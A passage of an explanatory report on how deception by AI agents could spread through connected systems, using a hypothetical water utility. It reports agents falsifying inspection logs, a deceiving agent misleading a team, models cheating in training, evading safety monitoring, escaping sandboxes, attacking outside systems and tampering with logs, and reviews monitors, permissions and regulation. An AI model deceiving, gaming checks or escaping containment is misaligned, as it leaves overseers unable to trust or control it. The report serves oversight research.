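R doesn't measure how quickly an error spreads, which is especially important for AI agents. Suppose R is 1.2, meaning each affected system passes the error to 1.2 others on average. If systems exchange reports once a month and discovery takes seven months, the error has time for seven steps and reaches 16 or 17 systems on average, provided the network is large enough. If they exchange reports every minute, those seven steps take seven minutes, and the error will have spread as far as it can long before anyone discovers it.

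Nobody has measured R for a real organisation's agents. The model shows that adding one more connection can matter much more than adding the previous one, but the utility can't use the model to work out how close it is to the point where that happens.

### What happens in experiments with AI agents?

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for running teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in teams with a reviewer.

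How far the error spread depended heavily on which agent had it first. When Xie and colleagues started with the agent that coordinated the others, the error reached 100% of the team in both frameworks they compared. When they started with an ordinary worker, it reached about 16% of the team in one framework and 10% in the other. The coordinator limited the spread as long as it didn't accept the error itself.

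Xie and colleagues also fitted a spreading model that allows for correction. In each round, an agent that reads an affected neighbour has a chance β of adopting the error, and an agent that has adopted it has a chance δ of dropping it. R is then roughly β × k ÷ δ, where k measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the same number of others, k equals that number.

For teams in which the agents broadcast to each other, the best fit had a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. Even if each agent read only one other, R would be about 15. The agents weren't especially likely to accept a false claim in any single round, but they hardly ever dropped it afterwards. Delay also made correction harder, because a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after about four.

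These results probably exaggerate how easily an everyday error would spread, because agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually affected the final result in 12% of cases or fewer, though more persuasive versions affected it much more often. A program that traced each claim to its origin and held back those that contradicted confirmed facts kept false claims from ultimately spreading in at least 89% of runs.

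*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate deception among five AI agents. Each saw part of a story about an object that people kept moving, and together they had to work out where it ended up. In the deceptive version, the researchers instructed one agent that had the answer to keep the others from finding it. They ran 120 stories with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

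With one deceiver among the five agents, a majority of the other four found the right place in 14.2% of runs, compared with 72.5% when all five were honest. About half of the failures with a deceiver ended in agreement on the wrong place, and the rest in no agreement. Grok-4.5 did best of the models when all the agents were honest but worst with a deceiver, so a team's performance in ordinary conditions did not predict how well it would cope with a deceiver.

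Honest agents also kept repeating the false account after the deceiver left the discussion. Adding observers who had seen nothing themselves made the group less likely to agree on the wrong answer, but no more likely to find the right one. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which honest agents remember and republish invented claims after the agents that invented them have withdrawn. Suspending the utility's reporting agent would therefore not be enough to stop its false claims from spreading if the purchasing agent had already copied them into its own notes.

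Part of the drop from 72.5% to 14.2% comes from the loss of a truthful report, because the deceiver had seen where the object ended up and lied instead of telling the group. But the same would be true at the utility, where the agent that falsifies the inspection log is also the one that should have recorded the missed inspection.

### Do honest agents correct each other?

Later agents sometimes correct the errors of earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents refine each other's answers in chains of three. A score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so the chain removed more errors than it added. The answers got slightly worse in other ways.

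Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave false background information to some members of a three-agent team. None of the agents was trying to deceive. When only one agent had the false information, the team did fairly well because the other two outvoted the misinformed one, not because they discussed the question. Three agents that voted without any discussion did just as well overall, and did 7 to 12 percentage points better on moral questions.

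Discussion did help when most of the team had read the false information. In those cases, discussion followed by a vote was up to 24 percentage points more accurate than voting alone. On one set of common-sense questions, one well-informed agent gave the team 48% to 81% of the benefit of three, while one misinformed agent did only 25% to 28% of the harm of three. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that agents adopted false testimony more readily than true testimony.

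The likely explanation is that the agents in Becker's experiment could often judge the answer for themselves. A language model can answer many common-sense questions, but it can't determine on its own where somebody left an object in an invented story. Inspections are more like the story, because an agent can spot an absurd claim about how pumps work but can't spot a false claim that a crew visited one on Tuesday unless it can see the location record of the crew's van.

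Adding one sentence to warn the agents that their information might be unreliable also raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when they voted, and did not significantly reduce it when the information was true. Adding such a warning would be sensible, but with only a general warning, the purchasing agent still wouldn't know which of ten thousand inspection entries to doubt.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites larger figures from earlier work, in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them. Such figures are easy to misread because *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses "error amplification" both for a ratio of error rates and for the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. If the 17.2 and 4.4 figures are ratios of failure rates, 17.2 is possible only where a single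 agent fails less than 6% of the time, since a team can't fail more than 100% of the time. The more general point, that a coordinator can catch errors before they spread, is consistent with what Xie and colleagues found.

### Who is able to stop it?

Even an organisation that discovers a false report may be unable to correct every system that used it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, according to the least that any two interacting agents have in common:

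| Tier | Who sets the rules | What the utility could do about a false inspection entry |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Pause all the agents, correct the log, and search every record for decisions based on it |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow an agreed framework | Correct its own agents and ask the contractors and the framework's operator to correct theirs |
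| Open environments | No central authority; some participants adopt common standards | Correct its own agents and publish a warning, without knowing who has relied on the entry |

The R model applies in all three tiers, but the utility has less control over R in each successive tier. It can require its own purchasing agent to check inspection entries, but it needs an agreement to require the same of a supplier's agent, and it may not know that a stranger's agent has read an entry.

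An organisation can also leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers may end up dealing with the customers' own AI agents. If a contractor starts using an agent instead of a person to read the utility's emails, the utility's network gains a system that the utility neither chose nor tested.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate in ways people don't want. The false inspection entry could spread without conflict or collusion, because only the first agent needs to do anything wrong. Collusion would make it much harder to stop, since the agents that should check the entry would have a reason to pass it on.

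### Has a deception by AI spread this way?

In none of the best-documented incidents of 2026 did an AI system's deception spread through real infrastructure. The blackout and the CrowdStrike outage involved no AI deception, and the experiments above took place in artificial settings. In the AISI test, the deception failed to convince the first person it targeted. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package did reach outside systems, but this looks more like recklessness than deception.

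A convincing case would need evidence that an AI system had misled someone or something, that a second system had acted on the falsehood, and that this had caused a failure in a third. Such evidence would be hard to gather because, as Reid and colleagues explain, the records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify, or the harm may come from many individually reasonable actions. If a pump failed and the utility had no spare, investigators might stop at the purchasing agent that cancelled the order for one.

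Small cascades could therefore happen without anyone recognising them. A large one would be harder to overlook, because investigators of major outages have the time and authority to reconstruct events, as the task force did after the blackout. The lack of a documented case is decent evidence that AI deception hasn't yet caused a disaster of that size, but only weak evidence that it hasn't caused smaller failures.

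### What are regulators examining?

Financial regulators have long dealt with trouble that spreads quickly from one bank to another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. It also said that shared technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together.

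Most financial firms still limit what their agents can do without human control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey of financial firms in which 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far.

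The Bank will include a scenario about advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyber-attacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a separate exercise in December 2026, financial authorities were to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. This would help them prepare for a cascade, in which no single authority may see the whole problem.

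The Bank of England is also studying whether trading agents would all react alike, as Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) will work with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank to have AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare the agents with simpler rule-based traders and look for whatever makes them act together under stress.

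Such herding can happen without deception. If a hundred agents read the same bad news and sell the same bonds, each may be doing what its owner wanted. The simulations could still show how quickly a false report would move a market, if the researchers include one. The descriptions of the Bank's tests mention cyber incidents, disrupted services and herding, but not an agent that misreports its own work to the systems around it.

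Breeden has also said that firms probably can't have a person oversee everything their agents do, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If she is right, regulators will have to ask how far an error could spread before a person sees it. A test in which everyone knows about the failure from the start can't show this.

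## Can more be delegated without more going unseen?

If people can't oversee everything an agent does, an organisation can still lower the number of undetected deceptions by making deception rarer, giving the agent fewer systems to act in, or keeping records that expose false reports. It can also make each missed deception less harmful and less likely to spread, which reduces the damage without changing the number.

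### Removing reasons to deceive

Anthropic has found that faulty training tasks cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour, especially tasks that a model can cheat at or can't complete without cheating. To see how much such tasks matter, the company trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

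This is good evidence that bad training can make a model more deceptive, but weaker evidence that careful training makes a model honest, because the experiment used an unusually high concentration of bad tasks.

Repairing training is slow. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Rewarding honesty directly can also backfire. One model learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and this was one of the reasons Anthropic discarded three days of the model's training. The company acknowledges that it still struggles to identify the most concerning behaviour before release.

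The water utility can't retrain its agent, but it can give the agent better instructions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is possible before they set it, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The utility could similarly let the agent record "no crew available" without lowering its score, so that the agent gains nothing from a false inspection entry. This takes almost no effort if the managers can accept worse-looking figures. But it works only for temptations that somebody has thought of, and the experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that prohibiting cheating usually doesn't eliminate it.

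### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation lets an agent that installs software updates write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. With narrower permissions, it could not have deleted the logs, whatever it was asked to do.

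The Anthropic break-ins support the same point, because the models could reach outside systems only through internet access that someone had left open by mistake. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to its most sensitive systems.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, and staff have to keep them up to date. The restrictions can also fail. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US standards institute wrote with two security agencies, advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

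Permissions also do not prevent an agent from making false statements within the systems it needs for its work. For example, an agent that can write only to an inspection log can still falsify entries in it.

### Keeping records the agent can't change

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents be unable to write to the logs of their own activity, and that a person review any request to delete a log. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with such logs, so this precaution is worth the modest effort. It preserves evidence for monitors and investigators, which should raise coverage and make past deceptions easier to trace.

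But a protected log proves only that the agent made an entry, not that the entry is true. To catch more false inspection entries, the utility needs something to compare them with. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide for organisations that run industrial equipment, suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. A power meter can show whether a pump ran, and an engineer standing next to the pump can hear whether it is running badly.

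Such checks work best for claims about physical events. No meter can show whether the agent gave its real reason for choosing one contractor over another. Meters and storage also cost money, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents produce logs so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract.

Each agent should also have its own identity in the records, so that engineers who find one false entry can look up everything else that agent wrote. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

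### Making a missed deception less harmful

Suppose the utility waits seven days before sending each parts order cancellation to the supplier. If half of all false inspection entries are discovered within a week, the delay prevents half of the wrongful cancellations. If nobody checks anything during that week, the delay only postpones the harm.

The utility can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If 0.8% of the utility agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, 50,000 actions a year would produce about 400 requests, or just over one a day. That may be few enough for an engineer to examine each one properly, which nobody could do for all 50,000 actions.

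An engineer's approval offers little protection against deception if the engineer knows only what the agent wrote. If the agent asks to drain a storage tank because a test found contamination, the engineer should see the test result directly from the laboratory.

### Stopping the spread

NIST recommends limiting communication between agents to the channels their operators intended, and using disposable infrastructure where possible. These measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to turn a shared internal system into a message board. They don't help when false information travels through an intended channel, as when the purchasing agent reads the inspection log. In that case, the utility could require the purchasing agent to check the location record of the crew's van before cancelling parts.

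Buying agents from several suppliers limits how many stations a single fault can affect. Suppose the utility has 20 stations and each supplier's model has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it deceive people wherever it is used. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all 20 stations are affected. If two suppliers cover ten stations each and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all 20 are affected falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance that ten are.

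The average is two affected stations in both cases. Using two suppliers therefore makes a disaster less likely without reducing the expected amount of deception. It also requires managing two contracts and learning two systems, and the benefit shrinks if the suppliers' models tend to share faults.

The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs. Because models often make the same mistakes, this will probably help most when the checking agent has evidence the first agent didn't supply.

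### Should the agent control the pumps?

Existing guidance comes close to answering this question for the utility. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

The utility could follow the second warning by leaving safety to its conventional controllers, which would keep each pump within fixed limits whatever the agent requested. The agent would only choose speeds within those limits, for instance to save electricity. CISA also recommends asking whether an established technology would work, and an ordinary scheduling program might well be enough. If the managers still want to use the agent, they need to decide what evidence would justify using it. The numbers below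 are illustrative.

The agent would make 50,000 changes a year. For three months, it only proposes changes and reports on their effects, while engineers operate the pumps and compare every report with the meters. This produces 12,500 reports. If none is deceptive, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 1 in 4,200, so up to 12 reports a year could still be deceptive.

The managers decide they could tolerate one undetected deceptive report a year, because the controllers limit the damage. They must therefore catch at least 11 out of 12, so coverage multiplied by the catch rate must be at least 0.92. If meters cover 99% of the changes, the catch rate must be at least 93%.

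To measure the catch rate, the engineers plant 60 false reports without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers catch all 60, they probably miss no more than 5% of false reports of that kind. The utility would then expect at most 0.7 undetected deceptions a year. If the reviewers miss even one of the 60, the evidence falls just short of the target, and the engineers need to improve the checks or test more cases.

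The acceptable delay in detecting a wrong setting depends on how long the town can cope with it. If the town's storage tank holds 12 hours of water, finding and fixing the problem within four hours leaves a reasonable margin. The engineers should test whether they can do this at night and at weekends too.

| What the utility checks | Evidence needed before the agent gets control | Reason to refuse or withdraw control |
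|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No deceptive reports among 12,500 | Any confirmed deception, or an attempt to alter the logs |
| Coverage | Independent meters record at least 99% of changes | Coverage below 99% in any month |
| Catch rate | Reviewers recognise all 60 planted reports | A missed report, unless further tests show that the catch rate is still at least 93% |
| Detection lag | Someone corrects the setting within 4 hours in every drill | Any drill or real case that takes longer |
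| Reversal | Staff return all pumps to known good settings within 30 minutes and can run them by hand for a week | A failed drill, or too few staff who can still do this |

CISA likewise recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and warns that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. The utility should therefore repeat the drills regularly. It should also count false alarms. If the checks wrongly flag 0.1% of honest reports, engineers will investigate about one false alarm a week, few enough to take each alarm seriously.

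Even an agent that passes should start with one station, because the trial tested it without control of the pumps, and good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices, but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. If the utility's agent deceives anyone at one station, the utility should withdraw control at every station that uses the same model. A new version of the model should have to pass the tests again.

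The trial can't show that the agent is honest enough to run without these checks. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 reports are deceptive, the utility would need about 300,000 clean reports, or six years of work. The decision therefore has to depend mainly on the meters, the drills and the limits on damage.

### What does caution cost?

Waiting six years for that evidence would also harm people. If an agent could prevent one burst main a month by adjusting pressure at night, the wait would allow 72 avoidable bursts. The managers probably wouldn't notice this harm, because nobody investigating a burst main considers whether delegating more to an agent would have prevented it.

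People also make mistakes and deceive their employers. The typical fraud in the fraud examiners' data lasted a year before anyone detected it, and an engineer, like an agent, can sign for an inspection that never happened. The utility should put its human operators through the same checks before it compares them with the agent. If it finds that people file five undetected false reports a year, an agent that files fewer than one would be an improvement. The comparison should still allow for the chance that copies of one agent all fail at once, which human operators rarely do.

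Safety work also takes people away from other work. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026 and paused most new features. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can take enough resources to undermine the benefit of having an agent that works on its own. Because people often come to approve requests by reflex, an organisation that requires approval for every step may slow its work and get very little protection.

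These are good arguments against restricting everything equally, but they are much weaker against a weekly visit to a random station, which delays nothing, or against requiring human approval for the few actions that can't be undone.

### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, to monitor the systems, and to suspend them if certain risks arise.

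These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Commission lists critical infrastructure among the areas with the December 2027 date.

Even then, the duties might not cover the utility's agent. For water supply, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, so the agent may fall outside it if the utility leaves safety to its conventional controllers, as it should.

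Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's oversight rules will work well for agents. Providers must design for oversight and tell their customers how to carry it out, but the Act doesn't clearly require customers to do so. Providers may also lack the information they need, because the companies that develop the underlying models don't have to disclose enough about them.

The more basic problem is that Article 14 assumes people can understand what an agent is doing in real time and can stop or reverse it. An emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and a rollback works only if there is a safe state to return to. Both conditions may fail when agents work in unfamiliar situations and take irreversible actions. The Act's assumptions hold fairly well for pumps, since engineers know which settings are safe. But even at a water utility, they hold poorly for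 undetected deception, because operators have no reason to stop an agent when every report looks normal.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, see another gap. Current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. They propose registering each agent to an identifiable person or organisation and having software check legal limits before the agent acts. They list testing this in practice as an open question.

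Ordinary liability law may already give organisations a reason to be careful. Blycha and colleagues argue that the published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, so a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But a court can act only on harm that somebody has discovered, so liability encourages precautions more than it exposes deception.

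### Voluntary commitments and company changes

In the United States, most of the new measures are voluntary. Under a White House accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply. Their chances of finding undetected deception will depend largely on whether they can choose which original records to examine. An auditor who reads only the company's own account could confirm that its procedures exist without learning whether they work.

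*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October guidance from NIST and its partners as the federal government's most detailed on securing the environments where developers test AI models. The guidance is mainly for developers and testers, but organisations that use capable agents may apply it too.

NIST defines a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures, including those that ensure human oversight. Unauthorised changes to physical equipment can count, and a pattern of false inspection entries probably would too. But the definition excludes anything the operator told the agent to do, so it wouldn't cover false entries ordered by managers. NIST also recommends checking that monitors work, recording near-misses, and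 strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident.

In response to the summer's break-ins, Anthropic added an automated check to its internal security tests. If the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that stayed inside its test environment and lied about its results would not trigger it. The company's wider monitoring of internal agents and its repairs to training have a better chance of reducing deception that nobody has yet recognised.

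| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it address undetected deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the people in charge have independent evidence to check |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary; due by 31 December 2026 | Possibly, depending on the auditors' access to original records |
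| NIST's key practices | Voluntary; published in October 2026 | Partly, through tests of monitors; much of the rest addresses known failures |
| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | Voluntary; published in May 2026 | Yes, through protected logs and independent checks of agents' reports |
| Anthropic's blocking of escape attempts | In use for internal security tests | No; it addresses a known failure |
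| Anthropic's repairs to training environments | Under way | Yes, if they make models deceive less often |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of training and testing | In use, according to the company | Yes, for deception that its monitors can recognise |
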